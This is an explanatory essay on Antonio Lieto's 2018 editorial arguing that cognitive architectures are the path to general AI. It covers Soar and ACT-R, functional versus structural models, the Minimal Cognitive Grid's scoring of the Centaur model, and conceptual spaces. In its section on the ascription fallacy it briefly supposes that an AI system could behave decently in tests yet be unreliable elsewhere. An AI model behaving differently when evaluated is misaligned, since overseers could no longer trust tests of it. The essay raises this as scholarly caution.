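# Antonio Lieto on the role of cognitive architectures in general artificial intelligence

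## Cognitive architectures and the argument of the 2018 editorial

A cognitive architecture is a model of the fixed parts of a mind (its memories, perception, learning and choice of action) and how they work together, or software that implements such a model. Researchers have built these systems since the 1970s, partly to explain human thinking and partly to pursue general AI, meaning AI that can handle the range of tasks a person can. In 2018 the journal *Cognitive Systems Research* published an editorial by four researchers who believe that work on cognitive architectures is the way to achieve general AI.

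*The Role of Cognitive Architectures in General Artificial Intelligence* (Lieto, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) is a three-page introduction to a journal special issue that its four authors edited. Antonio Lieto, the first author, was then a computer scientist at the University of Turin. He wrote it with Mehul Bhatt of Örebro University and the University of Bremen, Alessandro Oltramari of Bosch's research centre in Pittsburgh, and David Vernon of Carnegie Mellon University Africa in Rwanda. A preprint dates from August 2017 (Lieto, Bhatt and colleagues, 2017). The editorial reports no experiment and does not discuss scaling, which means improving AI mainly by using more computation, data and parameters, without designing in the parts of a mind.

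### Where the idea came from

The editorial credits the term "cognitive architecture" to Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, and his colleagues. Newell's project grew out of a complaint about psychology. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1972) praised a set of symposium papers he had been asked to comment on, then listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and 24 either/or questions that they were trying to settle, such as whether the mind processes things serially or in parallel. He feared that another thirty years of this work would add perhaps a hundred phenomena and forty questions without producing a theory of the mind.

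Part of the problem, in Newell's view, was that the theories left out the control structure, meaning whatever determines which mental operation runs next. A theory with a memory but no control structure is compatible with many ways of doing the same task, so a critic can always suggest another one and the dispute is never settled. Newell thought psychologists should build models complete enough to perform the experimental task themselves. He suggested they might also study one complex task, such as chess, from end to end, or write a single program that performs many different tasks. He later focused much of his attention on the single program, according to the Mind Hacks blog post *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015). This led to Soar, the architecture he worked on until his death in 1992.

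Newell thought AI had avoided psychology's trouble because, he wrote, new AI programs kept appearing that did everything their predecessors did and more. By 2006, Pat Langley, who works on an architecture called ICARUS, thought this view too generous. In *Cognitive Architectures and General Intelligent Systems*, he applied Newell's complaint to AI, arguing that the field had split into specialisms such as computer vision and planning, whose members seldom asked how their components might interact. The editorial cites this paper and makes a very similar case for studying whole systems.

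Langley also gives the most useful definition of an architecture. *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures* (Langley, 2017) describes it as a theory of whatever in cognition stays constant over time and across tasks, and compares it to the architecture of a building, which covers the floors, rooms and doors but not the furniture or the people. An architecture therefore specifies, for example, that a system has a long-term memory for facts and the form in which it stores them, but not the facts themselves.

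Many researchers use the term "cognitive architecture" more loosely. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) estimates that there are around three hundred architectures and reviews 84 of them. Only a few, including Soar, explicitly aim at general AI.

### One decision cycle in Soar

Soar and ACT-R are the two oldest and most widely used architectures. John Laird, who has worked on Soar for some forty years, explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) that they have the same main parts and a similar basic cycle, but that ACT-R's builders aimed chiefly to model human behaviour, while Soar's aimed to build general AI agents.

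The Soar manual illustrates the cycle with a toy task. Three blocks, A, B and C, lie on a table, and the goal is to stack A on B and B on C. The manual's version runs entirely inside the computer, but one can imagine the same program with a camera and a robot arm. The phases below follow Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022).

The cycle starts with input, when perception delivers a description of the scene to working memory, a short-term store that holds the current situation as small symbolic statements, such as "this object is a block", "its name is A" and "it is on the table". Procedural memory, the store of skills, consists of if-then rules. In the next phase, elaboration, every rule whose conditions match the contents of working memory fires in parallel. One rule infers that a block is clear because nothing is on top of it. Others propose operators, Soar's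 term for candidate actions. Each of the three blocks could go on either of the other two, so the rules propose six operators. Further rules may compare the operators and record preferences, for instance that one move is better than another or that a move is ruled out.

A fixed procedure then reads the preferences and selects one operator. The manual's program treats the six moves as equally good, so the choice is random. If the procedure selects moving B onto C, rules attached to that operator send a command to the arm, the camera reports the new arrangement, and the cycle begins again. Moving A onto B would then complete the tower. Laird estimates that real-time behavior requires a cycle of around 50 milliseconds, and Soar achieves this even with millions of items in its long-term memories.

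Soar learns when its knowledge is not enough to choose a move. If it is not allowed to choose at random, six proposals with nothing to separate them produce what Soar's developers call an impasse. Soar responds by creating a substate, a separate workspace in which the same cycle runs on the problem of deciding which move to make. There the program can try each move on an internal model and find that moving B onto C leaves one step to go, while moving C onto A would have to be undone. This yields a preference, which resolves the impasse. A mechanism called chunking then traces which facts about the original situation the result depended on and stores them as the conditions of a new rule. The next time those facts hold, the rule fires and Soar does not need to deliberate.

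In this example, Soar plans by applying its ordinary cycle to a gap in its own knowledge, since it has no planning module. ACT-R, by contrast, fires one rule at a time, and its working memory is a small fixed set of buffers, each holding one item. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of both systems, notes that ACT-R may retrieve a fact from long-term memory slowly or not at all, depending on the fact's activation. Activation is a number that reflects how recently and how often the system has used the fact. ACT-R also learns new rules by merging pairs that fire in succession, but it has to learn the same merged rule repeatedly before that rule displaces the originals.

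This machinery can't solve a problem until someone supplies the rules. The largest Soar system, a simulated fighter pilot for military training, has more than 8,000 of them. Writing rules by hand is slow and takes expertise. *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, to write them. In a test on a puzzle about measuring out one litre with a five-litre and a three-litre jug, the models wrote working Soar rules from plain-language descriptions more than 86% of the time.

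### What the editorial argues

Lieto and colleagues begin with three reasons researchers have built cognitive architectures. The first is to model on a computer what is constant in human cognition, across reasoning, control, learning, memory, perception and action. They associate this aim with the cognitivist tradition, which represents knowledge mainly as symbols and rules and which produced Soar and ACT-R. The second is to give an artificial system a basis for developing its abilities over a long period, roughly as a child does. This is a main concern of the emergent tradition, and the editorial lists an architecture for the iCub, a humanoid robot. The third is to reach human-level intelligence, which they equate with "General Artificial Intelligence".

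Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that most architectures developed after 2000 are hybrids that combine the traditions. They also found that symbolic systems plan and reason well but handle perception and changing surroundings less well.

The editorial's more important contrast, which applies across the traditions, is between researchers who try to model the mind and those who start from what a user needs. The first group uses simulations as scientific instruments. Building one can reveal something that a theory of cognition had left hidden, and may also produce better AI. Lieto and his co-authors report that, within this group, models that resemble the mind's inner mechanisms have prevailed over models that match only its functional organisation. The second group combines whatever algorithms will do the job, whether or not the result is a faithful model of cognition. Such a system may still perceive,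 anticipate, act, learn and adapt. Lieto and his co-authors regard it as a conventional system architecture rather than a cognitive architecture in the strict sense, but they do not dismiss it.

Lieto and his colleagues want to "keep alive both these different souls of research", one serving science and the other engineering, and to see how far the elements behind a success in one can be adapted for the other. The editorial gives no example of such a transfer, but Soar contains a good one. Its memory for facts uses activation, a mechanism first used in ACT-R. A Soar program that looks up "bank" while somebody is canoeing is more likely to retrieve the side of a river than a financial institution, because the idea of a river is already active. According to Laird, this both models human recall and tends to find the most relevant item, so a mechanism from a model of people also improved an engineered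 agent. Langley (2009), a survey written with Laird and Seth Rogers, makes the general point that modelling human cognition and building intelligent agents "are not antithetical goals".

The two groups need some way to compare results, since a cognitive modeller may want a program to make the same mistakes as people while an engineer wants no mistakes at all. As common ground the authors propose problems that people solve easily and machines find very hard. They name these:

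- common-sense reasoning about space, action and change, and about categories in language
- selective attention
- combining information from several senses
- learning from few examples
- getting planning, acting, monitoring and reasoning about goals to work together robustly

They add that specialised fields, such as the visual and spatial thinking used in design, could also serve. The list names areas of difficulty but gives no tasks, scores or pass marks, so two readers could disagree about whether a system had solved an item. It also mixes problems of integration, such as combining the senses and joining planning to action, with single abilities such as learning from few examples. A program might excel at learning from few examples and do nothing else.

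The 2018 editorial puts most weight on integration. It argues that combining all these functions raises research challenges beyond the study of any single component and calls for "an architectural level of abstraction". It considers solving these challenges crucial for building virtual companions, service robots, tutoring software and personal assistants. The editorial cites conferences and workshops where integrated systems were getting more attention, including a special track at the 2017 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and concludes that this approach "is the way to follow" towards human-level intelligence in a general setting. It adds that this goal was "still far from being achieved", despite constant warnings in the popular press.

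The rest of the editorial introduces the four articles in the issue. Dongkyu Choi and Langley trace how ICARUS changed over three decades. Lieto, Christian Lebiere and Oltramari argue that existing architectures contain too little knowledge and too few kinds of it. Ion Juvina, Othalia Larue and Andrew Hough add simple evaluations of good and bad to an architecture, and model their effect on memory and decisions. Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield give a robot an ethical layer that relies on simulation instead of the usual formal logic.

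### The argument and its missing premise

The editorial does not set out its reasoning formally. It can be reconstructed like this:

1. General AI needs many functions, such as perception, memory, learning, planning and action, combined in one system.
2. Combining them raises problems that nobody will find by studying the functions separately.
3. Those problems belong to the organisation of the whole system, which is what research on architectures studies.
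4. Therefore progress towards general AI requires research on how separate abilities work together in one system.

The editorial supports its conclusion, the integration claim, reasonably well. General AI needs many functions almost by definition. The editorial offers no evidence that combining them creates new problems, but Soar's history provides some. The computation needed to match rules against working memory rises steeply as that memory grows, so Laird and his colleagues could not simply keep everything a program knows there. They had to put long-term facts in a separate store and have the program fetch them when needed. Someone working only on rules, or only on storage, would have no reason to notice this problem.

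The integration claim implies that research on integration is necessary, but not that any particular architecture will succeed. Laird rated Soar against a list of abilities he considers important for human-like agents and gave it eight "yes" marks, five "partial" and two "no", for a sense of self and common-sense knowledge. He thought a harsher judge would change many of the "yes" marks to "partial", and he still saw "large gaps" in the field's ability to build agents that learn new tasks without close human guidance. He could not tell whether the lack of common sense was a fault in the architecture or just missing knowledge. The premises also do not establish that engineers must design the parts and their connections by hand. A system that acquired its organisation through training would still have to combine its abilities, and studying how it did so would arguably count as research on integration.

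The editorial's abstract goes further. According to the abstract, the main role of architectures in AI is to make general intelligence possible "through a detailed analogy" with how human cognition works and develops. This is the human-likeness claim, that a general system should be organised like the human mind. It does not follow from the four steps above without another premise, that the human mind's organisation is the only one that will work, or at least the best guide to one that will.

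That premise is hard to take for granted, because the editorial itself accepts that systems built purely to user requirements can show the attributes people recognise as cognitive. Langley's 2006 paper describes two established ways of integrating abilities without modelling a mind. In a multi-agent system, separate modules exchange messages in agreed formats, and each can work internally however its programmers like. In a blackboard system, the modules read and write a shared memory. Langley prefers cognitive architectures because, like Newell, he wants a unified theory of intelligence in which each design choice constrains the others. That is a good reason to make strong theoretical commitments, but it does not show that they have to be about the human mind.

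Langley's 2017 paper comes closer to supplying the premise. He argues that systems with the full range of human intelligence must reproduce all the major phenomena associated with it. But reproducing what people can do is a weaker demand than reproducing how they do it, and the two can call for different designs even within one architecture. Two of Soar's features are less human but more convenient for building agents. Its working memory has no size limit, unlike a person's. Laird says this can make complex AI agents easier to build, but also makes Soar less likely to capture human reasoning where short-term memory is the bottleneck. Soar also needs to learn a rule only once. To match the way people pick up skills, Laird's group had to modify the architecture so that it learned each rule several times before using it.

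Two examples cannot refute the human-likeness claim, and the borrowing of activation from ACT-R is evidence for it. Still, the editorial barely argues for the claim. It says that models constrained to resemble human mechanisms have prevailed "for both theoretical and practical reasons", but cites an earlier paper by Lieto and Daniele Radicioni instead of giving the reasons.

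## Why Lieto asks for human-like mechanisms as well as human-level results

Lieto has since given the reasons for human-like mechanisms that the editorial left out. Most of them concern explanation, because a program can match people's results without helping anyone understand how people achieve them. He made this case in a talk in Turin in May 2024, warning against the "behaviourist trap" of judging a mind by its behaviour alone. His slides are titled *Evitare la trappola comportamentista e la confusione tra sistemi human-like e human-level* (Lieto, 2024), roughly "Avoiding the behaviourist trap and the confusion between human-like and human-level systems".

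### Functional and structural models

In Lieto's terms, a functional model gives the same outputs as a mind, by any mechanism. A structural model must also resemble the mind in its inner components and how they work. He gives the example of birds and jets, which both fly, although studying a jet engine wouldn't explain how a sparrow stays in the air. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026), which Lieto co-wrote, classes all of today's main AI systems as only functional models, including language models and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

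Functionalism in philosophy, as Hilary Putnam proposed it in 1960, holds that what makes something a mental state is its relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states, whatever material it runs on. Lieto and his co-authors object mainly to a more radical version that took hold in AI, which holds that matching a mind's inputs and outputs is enough to explain it.

Nobody can build a completely structural model, and one would be of little use anyway. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, remarked in 1945 that the best material model of a cat is another cat, or "preferably the same" one. A perfect copy is as hard to understand as the original. Lieto notes in his slides that this problem arises even with complete simulations of very simple organisms, such as the worm *C. elegans*.

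The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out in 1979 that if a modeller places no constraints on a model, any program with the right outputs will do, while imposing every possible constraint results in a whole human being. Useful models lie between these extremes, so Lieto treats the distinction between functional and structural models as a continuum and asks which constraints a given model satisfies. Soar's unlimited working memory is nearer the functional end, while ACT-R's small buffers and imperfect recall are nearer the structural end.

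Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, point out that symbolic programs and neural networks can both fall anywhere along the continuum. Ordinary deep networks learn by backpropagation, which critics have long considered biologically implausible, whereas other networks imitate the spikes of real neurons. Likewise, fuzzy and probabilistic logics reproduce some of the flexibility of human reasoning, but there is no evidence that people reason with them.

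Lieto expects structural models to serve as experiments that test theories of the mind, and to advance AI on problems like those the editorial listed, such as common-sense reasoning. Only the second benefit would support the human-likeness claim, but both 2026 papers assert that benefit in passing and concentrate on the first.

### The ascription fallacy

The slides show the behaviourist trap as a chain of inferences. A person produces an output, and psychologists attribute it to an underlying competence. An AI system produces the same output, and an observer concludes that it has the same competence. Lieto calls this last step the ascription fallacy. For example, someone who passes a medical exam probably understands physiology, because people rarely pass such exams any other way. A program that found the answers in a lookup table would earn the same mark, but the mark would not be evidence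 that it understood anything.

He then extends the chain to existential risk. Once observers have ascribed the human competence to a machine whose output exceeds a person's, they also infer intentions, existential danger and "SkyNet", the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. In the slides, he labels the whole chain "wrong & unjustified".

That is a fair criticism of anyone who infers that AI has desires and intentions because it now outperforms people at tasks they perform with desires and intentions. But one can argue for existential risk without attributing desires or intentions to AI. The argument can start from what a system is able to do and what its training leads it to pursue, and neither has to resemble anything in a human mind for the system to be dangerous.

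Lieto's own position allows for this reply. Both 2026 papers accept that purely functional systems can perform impressively, and in his closing slide he suggests using such systems to explore "possible minds" that have our capacities but work differently. An argument from capability needs further premises, such as that the system's aims would conflict with ours and that people would fail to stop it, and the ascription fallacy does not bear on these. Recognizing the fallacy may even be a reason for caution, because we also cannot infer that a system which behaves like a decent person in tests has whatever makes decent people reliable elsewhere.

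### Scoring Centaur on the Minimal Cognitive Grid

Lieto proposed the Minimal Cognitive Grid in his 2021 book, *Cognitive Design for Artificial Minds*, to place systems on the continuum. He adapted it from Barbara Webb's list of seven dimensions for robots that model animals. He thought that two of her dimensions, biological relevance and structural accuracy, overlapped heavily and that she gave no clear method for assessing them. His grid has three dimensions: the ratio of functional to structural components, generality, and how closely performance matches people's. The 2026 papers express these as formulas.

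Da Pelo and colleagues apply the formulas to Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Binz's team further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They presented a model that predicts behaviour this widely as "a first step" towards a unified theory of cognition, which was Newell's old goal. The critics' framework, LAPITHS, is named after the people who fought the centaurs in Greek myth.

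The critics chose the two-step task, one of the best-known paradigms among the 160 experiments, because Binz's team had relied on it for claims about both behaviour and the brain. A player picks one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its own planet seven times in ten and to the other rocket's planet the rest of the time. The player then picks one of the two aliens there, each of which has a slowly changing chance of giving treasure.

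The task separates two ways of learning, which people combine. Suppose a rocket goes to the planet it rarely visits and the player finds treasure there. A "model-free" learner repeats rewarded choices, so it takes the same rocket again. A "model-based" learner uses the odds of each trip and switches to the rocket that usually goes to that planet.

Da Pelo and colleagues derive four constraints from the research on how people do this. The system should update its value estimates after each reward (weight 1/3). It should calculate the value of a rocket from the odds of reaching each planet and the value of what is there (1/3). It should hold the first choice in memory until the outcome arrives (1/6), and that memory should have a human-like limit of three or four items (1/6). Each constraint scores 1 if the system implements the mechanism and 0 otherwise. Centaur gets a 1 only for holding information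 in memory, so its structural score S, the weighted share of constraints it meets, is 1/6.

The functional/structural ratio is (1 − S) / (S + 0.01), where the 0.01 prevents division by zero. A ratio above 1 counts as more functional than structural, and Centaur's is 4.72. The formula 1 / (1 + R) then converts the ratio, R, into a score between 0 and 1, where higher means more structural. Centaur scores 0.17. This score simplifies to (S + 0.01) / 1.01, which is almost the same as S, as Donvito and Lieto acknowledge.

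Half of the generality score is the average across four cognitive domains, and the other half is the score for sensing and moving. A system without a body gets 0 for sensing and moving, so it can't score more than 0.5 overall. Centaur has no body, and it covers quantitative knowledge, reasoning and language but not vision, so it scores 0.75 on the cognitive half and 0.37 overall.

Performance match averages scores for accuracy, error patterns and response times. Centaur gets 0.93 for accuracy, and 1 for error patterns because it reproduces the spread of human players from model-free to model-based. Da Pelo and colleagues leave out response times, since a computer's speed depends on its hardware, so the match is the average of the other two scores, 0.96. Binz's team had offered an indirect measure of response times. People take longer over more uncertain choices, and Centaur's uncertainty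 accounted for 87% of the variance in their response times. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that a model that predicts people's choices well will produce this correlation automatically.

The total gives half the weight to structure and a quarter to each of the others:

0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.42

The critics tested their weights by changing them by 30% in either direction, and the total stayed between 0.32 and 0.51. They did not vary the yes-or-no judgements, which matter more. For example, Centaur fails the first constraint because its parameters stay fixed during the game. But it reads the whole history of the session before each prediction, so its predictions can change after every reward. Counting that as learning from feedback would raise S to 1/2 and the total to about 0.59.

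The second constraint is just as debatable. Da Pelo and colleagues accept that Centaur's behaviour is consistent with planning, but say it has no explicit representation of the odds of each trip. They infer this from the network's general design and do not report looking for such a representation inside it. The reliability of the 0.42 score therefore depends on a few judgements about what counts as having a mechanism.

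### Can other systems match Centaur?

Second, the critics looked for systems that predict people's behavior about as well as Centaur but that nobody would call models of the mind. They built five, each combining a general-purpose language model with a file of task information from which it could retrieve entries. None was trained on Centaur's data.

The measure of error is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log(*p*) over all decisions, where *p* is the probability the system gave to the choice the person made. Perfect prediction scores 0 and coin-tossing scores 0.69. The right-hand column below shows each error as a typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean of *p*).

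| System | Error | Typical probability of the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Best retrieval system (Llama 4 Maverick) | 0.54 | 58% |
| Cognitive model of the task | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without Centaur's extra training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick without reward information | 0.67 | 51% |
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |

All five retrieval systems beat the cognitive model, a standard combination of model-free and model-based learning. Four did significantly worse than Centaur. The difference between the best one and Centaur was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.095), but this is weak evidence that the two are equally good. The tests were also approximate, because the critics had to infer how much the scores of Binz's systems varied and estimate their own systems' probabilities by asking each one for the same decision 150 times. Centaur's probabilities came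 directly from the network, and the critics acknowledge that the comparison is not like for like.

A bigger problem is that the retrieval systems' files listed which aliens would give treasure in each round, which human players have to discover by trial and error. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current round's rewards, the error rose to 0.67 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.69 for GPT-5.1, close to chance. So the experiment does not show that an ordinary language model can do what Centaur does with the same information.

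This result illustrates the ascription fallacy rather well. The system can look up where the treasure is, so it cannot be solving the problem that a human learner faces, yet it predicted human choices better than a model that psychologists designed for the purpose. On this task at least, a good fit to human behaviour is little evidence of a human-like mechanism.

The brain-imaging comparison is weaker. Binz's team had brain scans of people playing the two-step task and could predict activity in brain regions from Centaur's internal states, with a correlation of up to about 0.37. The original Llama gave worse predictions, which the team took as a sign that the extra training had brought the model closer to the brain. Da Pelo and colleagues simply asked three of their retrieval systems to write down an activation value for each of 14 brain regions at every decision, and these values correlated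 with the human data at 0.93, 0.92 and 0.86.

These figures look far better than Centaur's but measure something else. The instructions included an example of a real activation profile, and the critics calculated each correlation across regions at a single decision. Some regions are reliably more active than others during the task, so a system that copied the example every time might do very well without predicting any change from one decision to the next. The critics concede that this may explain part of the agreement. Their result shows that correlations of this kind are easy to obtain, but Centaur's came from a harder test. Their better objection to Binz's team is that the extra training made less difference in the network's deeper layers, where the critics would expect more abstract representations. Lieto's blog post *Minimal Cognitive Grid* omits most of these caveats and describes the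 behavioural and neural predictions as "equivalent".

The team behind Centaur does not appear to have answered the LAPITHS paper directly, but Binz, Centaur's lead author, already accepts the paper's main point. In his grant proposal, *Modeling the Integrated minD At Scale*, he calls Centaur a black box that is "not explanatory in itself". He cites *Centaur: A model without a theory*, an independent critique by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues. The critique praises the dataset and reports that Centaur beat existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. Binz plans to give networks of the same type human-like memory, learning rules and planning, and then test which versions best fit human behaviour. The European Research Council has agreed to fund the project, according to Helmholtz Munich, the research centre where he works.

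Binz and Lieto still disagree about how to get there. Binz thinks it may be impossible to design a single model of the whole mind by hand, and wants to start from a trained network and add structure to it. He can also point out that a functional model like Centaur can already help researchers find an explanation, even if it does not contain one. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes how his team revised a simple, interpretable model of one task until it predicted people's behaviour nearly as well as Centaur. In one such case, they concluded that people were combining several rules of thumb, whereas an earlier comparison had favoured a strategy of weighing all the evidence.

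### What a low score means

Donvito and Lieto use the same grid to rank systems that handle analogies and metaphors. CogSketch, which compares drawings, scores highest, at 0.565. The Structure-Mapping Engine, the older program that CogSketch uses to find analogies, scores 0.549. It can work out, for example, that heat flows from hot coffee to an ice cube much as water flows from high pressure to low. Lieto's own metaphor generator, MET-CL, scores 0.413, and language models score lowest, at 0.324. The data on language models come from systems no newer than GPT-4o, so the performance figures are out of date, but newer models would not score much higher on structure unless their mechanisms also differed.

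The ranking has the same problem with what counts as a mechanism. Language models meet one of the six constraints, which is to draw new inferences from an analogy. Donvito and Lieto say the models don't do this in the way the theory defines it, but give them the structural point because their behaviour is equivalent. In the Centaur paper, behaviour that looked like planning received no credit.

The weights matter here too, because language models overtake MET-CL if all three dimensions count equally and sensing and moving is only one of five domains. Donvito and Lieto find this "paradoxical" and take it as a reason to prefer their original weights. A better reason is that they designed the grid to measure how much a system can explain about people, and mechanism matters most for that.

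The accuracy term reflects the same purpose. It is 1 / (1 + *d*), where *d* is the distance from the human baseline in either direction. On Raven's matrices, a well-known test of abstract reasoning, CogSketch got about 92% right, while the median for the best-performing age group was 73%. It loses as many points for this as it would for scoring 55%. That makes sense if the aim is to resemble people, but less so for Centaur, whose "human baseline" of 0.58 was the error of another cognitive model in predicting people. Centaur lost marks for predicting people better than that model did, though the effect on its total was less than 0.01.

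A grid built this way can't show whether a system is capable of general intelligence. A machine with a body could do everything a person can in all five domains and match human accuracy, errors and speed exactly, but if it shared none of the mechanisms in the reference theories, it would score about 0.505. It would rank below the Structure-Mapping Engine, which can't add two numbers or read a sentence.

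## Combining abilities and knowledge in one system

A cognitive architecture can connect separate programs for recognising objects, making plans and answering questions. It adds a shared memory and a procedure for deciding what to do next, so that something a camera picks up can interrupt a plan, or a remembered fact can change it. Joshi and Ustun note in *Augmenting Cognitive Architectures with Large Language Models* (2023) that Newell thought people could act in so many different environments because the mind combines knowledge from many sources on demand.

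Lieto mainly criticized existing architectures for having very little knowledge to combine. He made this criticism briefly in *Some Epistemological Problems with the Knowledge Level in Cognitive Architectures* (2015) and at length in *The Knowledge Level in Cognitive Architectures* (2017), which he wrote with Lebiere and Oltramari for the editorial's special issue. Both papers describe architectures as "general structures without a general content".

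### Too little knowledge, and too few kinds of it

The "knowledge level" is Newell's term for describing a system by what it knows and what it wants, without going into its mechanisms. If Maria wants coffee and knows where the kitchen is, anyone can predict where she will go without knowing how her brain works. Lieto, Kennedy and colleagues argue in *Higher-level Constraints of the CMC* that architecture researchers have played down this level for decades and concentrated on mechanisms.

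Builders usually give an architecture only the facts that a particular task requires. This confines the system to that task and makes the architecture hard to test as a theory of the mind. Finding one fact among fifty relevant ones is much easier than finding it among everything a person has learned, so success is weak evidence that the program retrieves facts as people do. Larger knowledge bases did not always help. The US defence research agency DARPA funded a project called Mind's Eye from 2010 to 2012, in which researchers connected ACT-R to three general resources on language and concepts. They loaded only the knowledge about events, because the system was meant to recognise events in video.

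Other groups linked ACT-R to DBpedia, a machine-readable version of Wikipedia, and to Cyc, which covers more than 230,000 concepts. In the companion article, Lieto and colleagues accept that these links largely solve the problem of size. They still object that such resources mostly describe concepts by strict conditions. Strict conditions work for an equilateral triangle, but in the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that everyday concepts depend on what is typical. For example, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

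Psychologists have since proposed that people store a prototype (a summary of typical features), exemplars (particular remembered examples), or a small theory of how the thing works. A penguin differs greatly from the prototype of a bird, but someone who remembers one penguin can easily classify the next. Experiments since 1989 suggest that people use more than one of these. Lieto and his co-authors therefore want an architecture to hold several kinds of description for the same concept and have a procedure for handling conflicts between them. They found that none of four well-known architectures did this. *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (Chella, Frixione and Lieto, 2017) adds a fifth, Sigma, which is based on networks of probabilities.

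| Architecture | How it stores concepts | What it lacked in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Soar | Symbolic structures | General knowledge; a way to reconcile typical features with definitions |
| ACT-R | Symbolic structures with activation | Prototypes and exemplars for the same concept (the modeller has to choose one by hand) |
| CLARION | Explicit symbols linked to a neural layer | General knowledge; categorisation by prototype or exemplar |
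| Vector-LIDA | Long vectors of numbers | General knowledge; categorisation by prototype or exemplar |
| Sigma | Networks of probabilities | A link to a large knowledge base; typical and strict reasoning in one system |

Laird, Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom used Soar, ACT-R and Sigma as the starting point for a "standard model of the mind", a statement of what researchers agree on about the mind's fixed structure. Chella and colleagues argued that any such model should also include a geometric level of representation.

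The complaint about size applies to any general system, since it needs broad knowledge however its builders organise it. The complaint about kind applies only in part. Any general system has to handle untypical cases such as penguins, but the demand for separate prototypes and exemplars comes from human psychology, so it depends on the human-likeness claim.

### Concepts as regions in a space

The companion article proposes three directions for research, including semantic pointers and an extension of ACT-R. Semantic pointers are vectors that summarise the activity of populations of neurons. A brain model called SPAUN had used them to reproduce three classic categorisation experiments, but it did not specify which process should take priority when several apply. The ACT-R extension would add a knowledge base called SCONE, which gives up logical completeness for speed. SCONE's knowledge bases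 were much smaller than Cyc.

Lieto has worked mostly on the remaining direction, conceptual spaces, an idea of the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. Each dimension of the space is a quality such as size, temperature or brightness. A concept is a convex region, which means that anything lying between two members of the category is also a member. The prototype is the centre of the region, exemplars are points, and similarity is closeness. Within one domain, such as colour, the distance between points *p* and *q* is

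*d* = √( Σ *wᵢ* (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)² )

where *wᵢ* is the weight of dimension *i*. Lieto's own system describes colours by lightness, green-to-red and blue-to-yellow. It puts a lion's beige at (63, 13, 32), the yellow of a tiger's fur at (80, −20, 94) and black at (0, 0, 0). With equal weights, the yellow is about 72 units from the beige and 125 from black, so a description of a big cat with yellow fur fits a lion better than a panther.

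Lieto, Chella and Frixione (2017), in *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures*, call conceptual spaces a "lingua franca" between symbols and neural networks. A region of a conceptual space can have a name that links it to an entry in a symbolic knowledge base. In some simple neural networks, each unit responds most strongly to inputs near a particular point, and a researcher can interpret the unit as a prototype.

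Conceptual spaces may also help a program combine concepts. A typical pet is furry and a typical fish is greyish, but a typical pet fish is neither, so a program cannot build the prototype of a pet fish by adding up the typical features of pets and fish. In a conceptual space, it can take the overlap of the pet and fish regions, whose centre may be far from the centres of both.

The difficulty with conceptual spaces is that somebody has to choose the dimensions and fill in the values. Lieto and his co-authors concede that no conceptual-space knowledge base approached the size of Cyc.

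### How DUAL PECCS solves a riddle

*Dual PECCS* (Lieto, Radicioni and Rho, 2016) describes a categorisation system built on these ideas. The system's entry for "tiger" contains a prototype with yellow fur and black stripes, an exemplar of a white tiger, and a formal classification of the tiger as a mammal and carnivore. The prototype and exemplar are in a conceptual space, and the classification is in OpenCyc, the open version of Cyc.

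The system also follows dual process theory, which divides thinking into fast, automatic processes and slow ones that follow explicit rules. Given the riddle "the big fish that eats plankton", it proceeds as follows:

1. It converts the sentence into features such as size and diet.
2. The fast process looks for an exemplar that is similar enough. If it finds none, it also compares the prototypes and picks the closest match overall. Here it proposes "whale".
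3. The slow process checks the proposal against OpenCyc. A whale is a mammal and so warm-blooded, while a fish is cold-blooded, and nothing can be both.
4. The system rules out "whale" and asks the fast process for its next candidate, "whale shark", which passes.
5. It returns both answers, the intuitive one and the consistent one.

The test used 112 short riddles of this kind, half meant to evoke a prototype and half an exemplar. The correct answers came from two experiments with people. In the first, thirty volunteers named the concept that a description brought to mind. In the second, ten junior researchers also named the representation they had used. When the developers encoded the riddles by hand, DUAL PECCS found the right concept for 100 of the 112 (89.3%). When the system extracted the features from the text on its own, it found 87 (77.7%).

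With hand-encoded input, the program also picked the same representation as people in 79 of those 100 cases. In the other 21, it chose an exemplar where people chose a prototype. For "the animal that eats bananas", people thought of monkeys in general, but the program thought of the roloway monkey. The developers had followed experiments in which people prefer exemplars when they have them, but the errors suggested that this preference weakens when a description is very general. Lieto hopes structural models will lead to discoveries of this kind.

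The slow check contributed much less. The companion article reports that it changed the fast process's answer in only one of 112 cases, replacing "whale", which was also the answer people gave. On these figures, the check corrected none of the 25 answers that differed from people's, since a wrong answer can easily be consistent with a formal definition. The formal knowledge was nearly useless by itself, with Cyc answering two riddles and DBpedia three. Lieto and colleagues acknowledge that the check did not significantly improve the results, and predict that it would help more in fields such as mathematics, where strict definitions apply.

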